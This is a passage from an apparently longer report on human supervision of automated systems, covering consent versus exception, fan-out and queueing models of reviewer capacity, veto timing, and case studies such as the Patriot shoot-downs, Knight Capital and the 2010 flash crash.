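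Cummings and colleagues, citing Billings, warn that too little automation causes problems, as does too much. With too little, routine tasks overload operators when time is short, and the operators make inconsistent decisions. Requiring consent for each action tends to overload operators because they must answer every proposal.

A descent clearance shows how consent works in an airliner. Air traffic control tells the crew to descend and may also tell them to cross a certain point at a certain altitude. A pilot enters the clearance into the flight management computer, which calculates and displays a new path. The pilot then presses a key to put the path into effect. To judge the proposal, the pilot has to know whether the clearance makes sense and whether the computer will carry it out as intended.

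Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots can do this. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to a series of clearances. Each scenario contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse the proposed action or intervene. The study also varied time pressure and display design.

The conflicts were of two kinds, which Olson and Sarter (1999) had defined earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may contradict a regulation or another constraint on the flight, or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or does the task in an undesirable way.

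Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation doing more than expected. When a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight management computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the approach, because these may no longer apply. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check the indications that should confirm what they expect, so they often don't check for this unexpected deletion. A goal conflict is easier to find because the pilot can compare the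 clearance with known facts, such as the aircraft's present altitude.

Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the relevant information still failed to detect the error. He blames the page's clutter of similar-looking numbers. Anyone who judged an approver's understanding of a proposal by a log of opened pages would therefore overestimate it.

Olson (1999) reported in his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, that high trust in air traffic control contributed to missed conflicts, but so did low trust in the automation. People scrutinise a trusted source less, which explains the first result. The second is surprising, because distrust should make people check more. Pilots who distrust the automation may use it less and so know less about how it behaves, though this is a guess.

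Detection may well be worse in ordinary flying. Every scenario contained a conflict, which is far more than pilots normally meet, and even an ideal observer catches a smaller share of faults when they are rarer, as the arithmetic on rare faults showed. On the other hand, the pilots may have been less careful because a mistake in an experiment endangers nobody. The study also can't show whether the same pilots would have done better with a veto, because they all worked under consent.

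### Consent and exception with several aircraft

Researchers have used simulations of unmanned aircraft to compare consent with management by exception, in which the machine goes ahead unless the operator objects in time. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) summarises experiments by Ruff and colleagues in which one operator supervised up to four aircraft. Consent produced the best performance scores, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust.

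This is decent evidence for consent with a handful of aircraft, but it may not extend to heavier workloads. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also cite experiments in which performance under consent fell sharply as workload rose. In another experiment they cite, exception improved performance at scheduling and carrying out high-level tasks. They still consider exception dangerous in uncertain settings such as military command, because it makes operators more likely to accept the computer's decisions without checking them.

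Requiring consent doesn't stop operators from accepting proposals unchecked, though. Dunlap and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, tested a system in which unmanned combat aircraft proposed plans and the operator accepted or rejected them or submitted an alternative. The proposals were usually correct, and operators began accepting them automatically. At the higher levels of automation, operators destroyed more objects that weren't targets. Dunlap and colleagues tested groups of four, six and eight aircraft, and limited their final design to four.

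### Calculating how many processes one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of machines or processes that one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. (They prefer to speak of interaction effort, because most of the work happens in the user's head and is hard to time.)

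A robot's full cycle lasts for the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the person is busy only during the interaction. The number of interactions that fit into one cycle is therefore

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a process runs unattended for 10 minutes and then needs a 2-minute review. The cycle lasts 12 minutes, so one reviewer can serve six processes. This only works if each process stops just as the reviewer finishes with the one before, and if the reviewer never rests.

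Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs attention. (It also waits while the operator works out what to do, but they count this as part of the interaction time.) Their formula is

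fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each process in the example waits 3 minutes for its review, fan-out is 10 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 3, half the original figure.

Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to a simulation in which operators supervised four highly autonomous aircraft on a mission against air defences. Operators monitored the aircraft, changed their plans when something unexpected happened and sometimes armed and fired the weapons themselves. Including waiting time reduced the calculated limit on how many aircraft one person could supervise by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had lost situation awareness and didn't know an aircraft needed help. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper bound, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person could actually handle.

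The formula is also odd because it treats waiting as if it used up the reviewer's time. With three processes that each run for 10 minutes, wait for 3 and take 2 to review, the reviewer works for only 6 minutes in every 15. Three processes is a reasonable limit if they wait because the reviewer doesn't notice them. It makes less sense if they wait in a queue, because a reviewer who is free 60% of the time will rarely have a long queue.

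Queueing time depends on the number of processes, so it can't be put into a formula as a fixed number either. The next table keeps the averages of 10 minutes unattended and 2 minutes per review but lets both vary at random, with many short times and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). In this model, the reviewer notices every request and answers them in order.

| Processes | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait before a review starts | Processes running at any moment |
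|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 min | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 min | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 min | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 min | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 min | 4.6 |
| 10 | 98% | 8.4 min | 4.9 |

With six processes, the number the simple formula allows, each would wait nearly 3 minutes for the reviewer, and on average only four would be running. Increasing the number to ten would add less than one running process on average. The average cannot exceed five, because the reviewer can restart only one process every 2 minutes and each then runs for 10 minutes.

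### How well fan-out describes real supervision

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured fan-out in races of eight people, each with 18 robots to search simulated mazes. Nobody could use all 18, so the average number of active robots gave an estimate of fan-out. The races had cash prizes because some paid volunteers in earlier runs had made little effort, which lowered their fan-out.

In mazes with many obstacles, participants kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around them. With fewer obstacles, participants kept nine of the route-planning robots active. The number of robots one person can supervise therefore depends heavily on how much the robots can do alone and how difficult their surroundings are.

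The equation fit these races quite well. All the robots had the same controls, so each interaction should have taken about the same effort. When Olsen and Wood divided the time a robot stayed active by the measured fan-out, they got similar values for all three types of robot. The equation failed with the least capable robots when the maze didn't fit on the screen. Users were then so busy steering a single robot that they did little planning.

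Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling that robot's goals and problems, deciding what to do, and giving the command. The first two steps take longer with more robots. When Olsen and Wood slowed one type of robot so that each could run longer between commands, fan-out rose from 1.6 to 4.4 and the estimated effort per interaction rose by nearly 40%. If a review took 2.8 minutes instead of 2, the reviewer in the example could serve between four and five processes, even on a perfect timetable.

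Neglect time can be misleading too. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but this overestimated how long people would leave them, because users stepped in early when they saw trouble coming or didn't trust the robot to solve a problem by itself. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the standard form of fan-out also ignores machines' false alarms. If each process in the example stopped halfway through its 10 minutes for an unnecessary 2-minute question, fan-out would fall from 6 to 3.5.

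A high fan-out isn't always good. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can increase neglect time just by making the robot slower, since it then takes longer to run into anything. The user could supervise more robots, but each would get less done. They also describe a robot that can work alone for a long time but needs its orders written in formal logic, which could take so long that the user would be better off with a simpler robot.

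### The queue of requests

An organisation may have requests coming from many processes and want to know how long each will take to get an answer. Suppose a reviewer can clear 30 requests an hour, or one every 2 minutes on average. In the simplest random queue,

mean time to an answer = 1 / (requests the reviewer can clear per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

with the result in hours. The time includes the review itself.

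| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer | Average number of unanswered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 min | 0.5 |
| 20 | 67% | 6 min | 2 |
| 25 | 83% | 12 min | 5 |
| 28 | 93% | 30 min | 14 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 min | 29 |
| 30 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 20 to 28 requests an hour increases the work by 40%, but it makes the average wait for an answer five times as long because requests arrive unevenly. Sometimes none come in for ten minutes, and the reviewer can't use that time to answer later ones. When several arrive together, the reviewer needs spare time afterwards to catch up. At 20 requests an hour there is plenty of spare time, but at 30 there is none, so every backlog adds to the last.

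Some requests take much longer than average to get an answer. At 20 requests an hour, about 8% take more than 15 minutes. The delay may not matter if the process is editing a file, but an aircraft uses fuel while it waits and may be flying towards a threat.

These results assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary at random as in the earlier example, and that one reviewer takes requests in order without breaks. They also assume that nobody withdraws a request and that the reviewer works at the same speed however long the queue is. The times are long-run averages. At 28 requests an hour, if the reviewer starts each morning with an empty queue, the average time would still be below 30 minutes at the end of an eight-hour day.

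These delays depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly 2 minutes, the mean time to an answer at 28 requests an hour would be 16 minutes instead of 30. Bursts of requests, for example when one fault stopped several processes at once, would lengthen it. A process that must stop until it gets an answer sends no further requests in the meantime. With ten such processes, the queue can never exceed ten requests, but an overloaded reviewer would leave most of the processes waiting.

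### Delaying the work or examining it less

A reviewer who can't keep up has to let requests wait or spend less time on each. Suppose 40 requests an hour reach a reviewer who can clear 30. If each request gets a full review, the backlog grows by ten an hour. To answer within 6 minutes on average, the reviewer would have to clear 50 an hour, which leaves 72 seconds for each instead of 120.

The signal detection model from the discussion of rare faults gives a rough estimate of how shorter reviews affect accuracy. Suppose that 1% of proposals are harmful, that a 2-minute review gives a sensitivity of 2, and that sensitivity grows with the square root of the time spent, as it would if evidence accumulated steadily. A 72-second review then has a sensitivity of about 1.55. If approving a harmful proposal is ten times as bad as refusing a sound one, an ideal reviewer's catch rate falls from 44%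 to 24%. If it is a hundred times as bad, the catch rate falls only from 84% to 78%, but the reviewer refuses about 22% of sound proposals instead of 16%. Some of the refused proposals will come back as new requests and lengthen the queue.

This reviewer still looks at every proposal. Approving everything unread would clear the queue fastest but catch no mistakes. Reviewers are tempted to do it because everyone notices a delay, while an unread approval usually does no harm. Dunlap's operators had the same reason to accept plans automatically, and a programmer who gets frequent permission prompts from an AI agent has it too.

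Operators seem to perform worse well before they run out of time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when their utilisation, the share of time spent actively working on a task, exceeded 70%. In the queue above, 70% corresponds to 21 requests an hour and a mean time to an answer of just under 7 minutes. Staying below that level keeps delays short and may also protect review quality.

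The 70% figure is a rule of thumb from particular simulations, and operators' performance probably doesn't change abruptly at that point. But experiments on supervising missiles in flight do show a limit. Cummings and colleagues report that operators' performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, and that at 16 they had no more time to give to the task. This happened whether events came slowly or quickly, even though the missiles flew themselves and operators made only high-level decisions.

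Low utilisation doesn't prove that review is careful, though. Cummings and Mitchell call it a gross measure because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of interaction. A reviewer who gets 20 requests an hour and spends 2 minutes on each is busy 67% of the time. If the reviewer cuts that to 30 seconds each, utilisation falls to 17%. A manager who looked only at utilisation might conclude that the reviewer could take on more processes.

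An organisation can also remove the queue by switching to management by exception. When Cummings and Mitchell tested this in a simulation, it should have spared the operators most of the queueing, but the operators still failed to notice when aircraft needed attention, and this alone reduced predicted capacity by 36%.

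## Veto during operation, and automation that acts faster than people

Under management by exception, the machine goes ahead unless the supervisor objects, so silence counts as permission. But a supervisor may be silent because they have fallen asleep or are looking at the wrong screen, rather than because they have studied the action and agree with it.

Some supervisors can veto an action before the machine takes it, as Patriot operators could for about 15 seconds. Others can only interrupt a series of actions already under way, like a trader watching a program buy shares. The important measure for the first group is the chance of stopping a given action, and for the second it is how much the machine does before they stop it.

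### The chance that a veto succeeds

A veto works only if the supervisor notices that something is wrong and their intervention time is shorter than the window for objecting:

chance of a successful veto = chance of noticing × chance of being in time after noticing

If the supervisor has a 50% chance of noticing a harmful action and an 80% chance of then objecting in time, the chance of stopping it is 40%. Out of ten harmful actions, the supervisor would miss five, object too late to one, and stop four. Under management by consent, the same supervisor would stop five, because the machine would wait for approval. The real difference could be larger, since management by exception doesn't require the supervisor to look at each action.

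The next table shows how much a longer window can help if intervention times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 9 seconds and σ = 0.6. These values were chosen so that about 80% of interventions occur within 15 seconds.

| Window | In time, if noticed | Successful vetoes, 50% noticed | Successful vetoes, 90% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| 10 s | 57% | 28% | 51% |
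| 15 s | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| 20 s | 91% | 45% | 82% |
| 30 s | 98% | 49% | 88% |
| 60 s | 99.9% | 50% | 90% |

Lengthening the window from 15 to 60 seconds raises the success rate from 40% to 50%. Raising the chance of noticing a fault to 90%, with the window still at 15 seconds, brings the success rate to 72%. But the detection experiments showed that noticing is hard to improve when faults are rare.

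The formula's result is still too high, because a supervisor can notice something odd and draw the wrong conclusion. If they judge correctly in only 70% of the cases they notice, the 40% falls to 28%. Confusing cases also take longer to judge, so a timeliness figure from tests with obvious faults will be too high for confusing ones.

### How much happens before a stop

When the machine is already acting, the supervisor also needs to know how far it will get:

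actions completed before a stop = action rate × intervention time

A machine that acts once every 2 seconds completes 15 further actions during a 30-second intervention. If ten such machines develop the same fault and one command stops them all, they complete 150. If an organisation can tolerate only three wrong actions from one machine, the supervisor has to stop it within 6 seconds, or, if the intervention still takes 30 seconds, the machine has to slow down to one action every 10 seconds.

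This is a count of actions, so it doesn't measure harm. Fifteen bad edits to a document may take a minute to undo, while a single deletion could destroy the only copy of a database. The count also starts at the first sign of trouble, so it leaves out whatever the machine did before anyone could have known something was wrong. That delay has mattered in incidents with AI agents too.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

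Official accounts do not clearly show that the Patriot incidents of 2003 were missed vetoes, though writers on automation often treat them that way. The Register (2004) quotes a British Ministry of Defence summary of the first incident. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Tornado jet, the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The battery had mistaken it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery's crew had reason to think that they were the target.

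US Central Command said in a statement in Aerospace Daily & Defense Report that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules. It sounds more like the crew acted on the computer's classification than that they were too slow to reject it. If so, more time to veto would have helped only if they had used it to discover that the classification was wrong.

They had few means of doing so. In a published summary of its classified review, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly to a radar had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Data links between air defence systems were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone", in some cases with only a weak connection to its own battalion headquarters. The operating protocol was largely automatic,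 and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills in keeping track of aircraft had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

There was a good reason for automatic operation. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) argue that faster threats make automated support unavoidable in air defence. The Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, probably destroyed every one, and prevented any damage or deaths from them. Requiring crews to deliberate over each target could have led to deaths.

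But the heavy missile attacks for which such a protocol makes sense never came. During the 30 days of the campaign, there were about 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine missiles. The two mistaken shoot-downs amount to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but they make up 18% of the 11 engagements in the Defense Science Board's summary. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, a large share of the targets identified by even a very accurate classifier are wrong, and an operator who has learned to trust it has no quick way to tell which ones.

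The board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with the software, displays and training to support it. It also admitted that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes, so nobody can say how many of the three deaths a better veto would have prevented.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because of a fault in the program that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

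The program split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, without retesting the function. When the new orders activated it on the eighth server, it sent child orders indefinitely.

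| Time on 1 August 2012 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins to send e-mails that mention the old function by name. Knight staff receive 97 of them before trading opens, but nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Senior staff see large positions building up in an account for unmatched trades. |
| Next 45 minutes | Technicians look for the cause while the program keeps trading. In one attempt at a fix, they remove the new code from the seven good servers, which then begin to make the same mistake. |
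| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders. The program has turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. |

Four million trades in 45 minutes is nearly 1,500 a second. At that average rate, a supervisor who stopped the program after 30 seconds would still have let through about 44,000 trades. If the loss had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, those 30 seconds would have cost about $5 million. This estimate is rough because the rate varied and the loss depended on the price at which Knight could get rid of the shares. Still, even an excellent human response would have been expensive, though far cheaper than the actual one.

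Knight's staff had much longer than 30 seconds, and senior people saw the symptom at the opening but didn't understand it. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the ones they were seeing came from. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, didn't show the limits they should have compared the positions with, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The e-mails named the faulty function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The intervention took about two and a quarter hours from the first e-mail. Intervening in the first 89 minutes would have cost the least, since the faulty trading had not yet started.

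The technicians also made their task harder by trying to repair the program, which required finding the cause. They could have disconnected it knowing only that it was doing something badly wrong. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, an employee who disconnected it would have had to defend the decision to customers whose orders went unfilled. Someone in that position may well prefer to spend another few minutes looking for the bug.

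### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within minutes. The fall involved the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The timeline draws on reports of the official findings in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and a blog post by Drum (2010).

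| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund manager's program starts to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorb the first sales. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The same traders sell aggressively. |
| 2:44 to 2:45:28 | They pass contracts back and forth among themselves, because too few other buyers want them. |
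| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. Prices stabilise and then begin to recover. |
| 2:51 | The fund manager's program stops selling. |

The program's instructions made matters worse by telling it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 9,000 in the next, and if traders then resold these among themselves until volume doubled, it would sell 18,000. The program sold more as volume rose, even when the increase came from the same few firms trading with each other rather than from new buyers.

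By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, an average of about 45 a second. If someone had needed 30 seconds to stop it, it would have sold about 1,350 more, worth about $70 million. The real number could have been higher, because the formula for actions before a stop assumes a constant rate and volume was rising.

The exchange's safeguard didn't depend on knowing why prices were falling. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says that the pause led to the rally by letting market participants enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but a presentation by the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (SEC and CFTC, 2010), also dates the rebound from the pause. This is one event, and prices might have recovered anyway. But a halt in the fund manager's selling can't explain the recovery, because its program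 went on selling for more than five minutes.

Five seconds is also very little time for a person to react. In driving experiments, much of it would pass before the driver touched the brake. Many of the orders that arrived during the pause probably came from other programs, whose designers had decided in advance how the programs should respond when prices looked wrong.

### Too slow, or too confused

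More time helps a supervisor who knows what to do but can't do it fast enough. It helps much less when the supervisor doesn't understand the situation, unless they can use the time to learn more about it. The clearest example of the second problem is Knight, whose staff had 45 minutes and increased the damage with one of their attempted repairs.

The Patriot crew had little time, and the information that could have corrected them wasn't on their screen. In some cases, the people who might have had it were hard to reach. In the 2010 crash, the markets moved too fast for people to follow. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators released preliminary findings after 12 days and their main report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, only on 30 September, so a safeguard that waited for their explanation would have acted too late to help.

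A supervisor needs to understand less when stopping is safe. Closing a market for five seconds does little harm, and disconnecting Knight's program would only have annoyed some customers. In such cases the supervisor can follow a crude rule, such as "stop if positions exceed the limit", instead of diagnosing the problem. A Patriot crew can't do this, because holding fire may kill them if the object on the radar is a missile. They have to decide what the object is before they can know which choice is safe.

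### Where human control goes when a veto is too slow

If people can't intervene in time, they have to exercise control before or after the machine acts, or leave the decision to it.

Limits set beforehand let someone make the decision without time pressure. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The SEC's rules already required brokers to have controls that would block orders above preset thresholds. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which apply the same idea to air defence.

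An automatic stop has to respond to the right measurement. Knight also had a control that kept each order's price within 9.5% of the best price on the market. It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss. Even if it had applied to them, it would have checked their prices, when the sign of trouble was the number of orders. The exchange's pause in 2010 worked better because it responded to activity across the whole market. Such stops can also interrupt legitimate activity, and people who get too many false alarms will be tempted to raise the thresholds.

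Enforced delays reduce the action rate. If the machine in the earlier example had to wait 10 seconds between actions, it would take three more actions during a 30-second intervention instead of 15. The delay also slows harmless actions. Delays therefore suit actions that are rare, harmful and not urgent, such as deleting an archive, but not urgent ones such as intercepting a missile.

Reversing an automated action afterwards works only where the damage can be undone, so it is no help once a missile has hit its target. Exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, and after the 2010 crash CME Group asked for uniform standards, set in advance, on when to do so. Traders need to know which trades will stand, because someone who bought during the fall and sold in the recovery could be left with only the sale if an exchange cancelled the purchase.

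The remaining option is to let the machine act on its own. The automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began installing in its F-16 fighters in 2014, does this when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment when recovery is still possible, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It waits longer than an attentive pilot would, so it rarely interferes with normal flying.

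The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In a 2016 training flight, a student blacked out in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of its dive while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Counting saved pilots usually involves guessing what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt in this case because the pilot was unconscious in a dive. Giving him a veto or asking for his approval could not have helped, because he was unable to notice the danger or act on it.

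Pilots keep formal authority because they can override the system, but in practice the system makes the decision, because it acts only when hardly any time remains. This works well because the danger is easy to define and the same manoeuvre is nearly always right. MCAS on the 737 MAX also acted without the pilots' approval, but it relied on a sensor reading that could be false. Automation that takes over a decision needs better evidence than automation that only makes a suggestion, because people may not get a chance to correct it.

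### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has to deal with the problem the Patriot crews had. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that both versions define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. The definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who can step in to stop an attack.

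Autonomous weapons normally have to pass a review by senior officials, but the directive exempts some defensive ones. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the exceptions, including one for weapons that defend installations and their personnel against "time-critical or saturation attacks" under an operator's supervision. A time-critical attack leaves little time to respond, and a saturation attack sends more missiles or aircraft than the defenders can deal with one by one. Other exceptions cover the defence of crewed and remotely operated vehicles. The Department of Defense's 2012 text already allowed supervised weapons to respond to such attacks, as long as they did not select humans as targets. The 2023 exceptions for supervised defence refer to "materiel targets", which presumably still include an aircraft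 with people inside.

Many officials believe the policy is stricter than it is. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes an Army colonel who said in 2021 that a person had to authorise each engagement at some point, and says he was "simply wrong". The directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each engagement.

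Defenders of this approach think human oversight should rest on the judgement of the people who authorise a weapon's use and remain accountable for it. An essay in War on the Rocks argues for dropping the language of "in", "on" and "out" of the loop, because it falsely suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have. A soldier who fires a guided missile usually can't reconsider once it is in flight. In a saturation attack, requiring a person to approve each interception could also let most of the incoming missiles through.

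Critics reply that supervision can be too limited to count. In her 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty classed weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argue that the 2023 directive could help bring such weapons into use when it should control them. They want a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. Until there is one, they ask the Defense Department to conduct its reviews openly and limit its use of waivers. Breaking Defense notes that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

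The dispute became more urgent in April 2026, when the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the guidance, which Bloomberg obtained, envisions a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move towards management by exception. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but did not explain how this fits with the guidance.

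On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell in early September, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 wording. Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how the department would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is a more basic problem, and favours updating the definitions over rewriting them.

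The Patriot record supports the critics' claim that an operator with a few seconds and only the computer's picture of the sky may be unable to stop a wrong shot. It also shows why a military would want fast automatic defence, and that the important human decisions came earlier, when commanders chose the operating mode and the Army decided how to train the crews. If human judgement belongs at that earlier stage, reviewing a weapon before it is used matters a great deal, yet supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. The exemption would be easier to defend if the department had to demonstrate, using real crews, that operators can recognise a friendly aircraft and reject the shot in the time available. Owners of nuclear plants already have to do this kind of demonstration for manual actions during a fire.

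## Measures that keep supervisors able to intervene

If real crews failed such a demonstration, the military could give them more time, restrict what the weapon may do by itself, or try to make the crews better at intervening. Human factors researchers have tested several ways to improve intervention, mostly in simulators and often with students. Their experiments provide more evidence on whether people notice and understand a failure than on how quickly they correct it.

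### Leaving part of the task with the person

With intermediate automation, the machine does some of the work, but the person still has to choose or act. This should prevent the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed for lost awareness.

*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a good test of this, which used a simplified version of NASA's robotic arm simulator. Participants moved the end of the arm to a target while avoiding hazards, and had to work out its position from three camera views. They steered by hand, steered with a line that showed how far they were off the planned path, or let an autopilot follow the line. After several hours of practice, they completed six trials with correct coordinates. The seventh trial used wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the alarm for nearby hazards had also failed.

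The autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy when the coordinates were right, but the worst results when they were wrong, judged by collisions with the table and entries into forbidden zones. The line also improved on manual steering, and it did little harm when it was wrong, perhaps because participants were still steering and saw where the arm was heading. However, routine movements were slower and less accurate with the line than with the autopilot. Each participant met only one failure, which made the surprise realistic but provided only one observation per person.

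Sharing the work doesn't always help. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people did worse when they generated options jointly with the computer. They may have lost time comparing its list with their own, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason. A designer who wants to keep people involved would do better to give them a whole step, such as the final choice, than to split a step between them and the computer.

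### Handing the task back for a while

Adaptive automation changes how tasks are divided between the person and the machine during the work. The machine can take on more when the person is overloaded, or hand work back so that the person doesn't drift out of the loop. Only handing work back is meant to reduce the number of failures the person misses.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested temporary returns to manual control in three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only participants who had been monitoring the automation poorly did so. The control groups kept the automation throughout.

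All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups detected significantly more. The benefit outlasted the manual work, so a supervisor may not need to do the task by hand for long. But participants may have improved because they stopped taking the automation for granted, learned what a malfunction looks like, or simply welcomed a change of activity.

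Frequent manual work may make supervisors worse at their other tasks. *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004) describes an experiment in which people controlled a task that was automated for 20, 40 or 60% of the time and manual otherwise, while also monitoring a second task. They monitored the second task better when they had automation for longer, because it freed some of their attention. Low levels of automation gave the best performance on the main task, while intermediate levels gave higher situation awareness but neither better performance nor lower workload. Low-level automation did not work best with the longest automated periods, so a designer can't just combine the best level with the best schedule.

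*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and failure handling by about 0.30, and lowered workload by about 0.50. These figures deserve caution because all three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate, which is surprising for outcomes measured in different sets of studies. The failure-handling category also includes situation awareness scores, so the 0.30 doesn't show how much better people recovered from failures.

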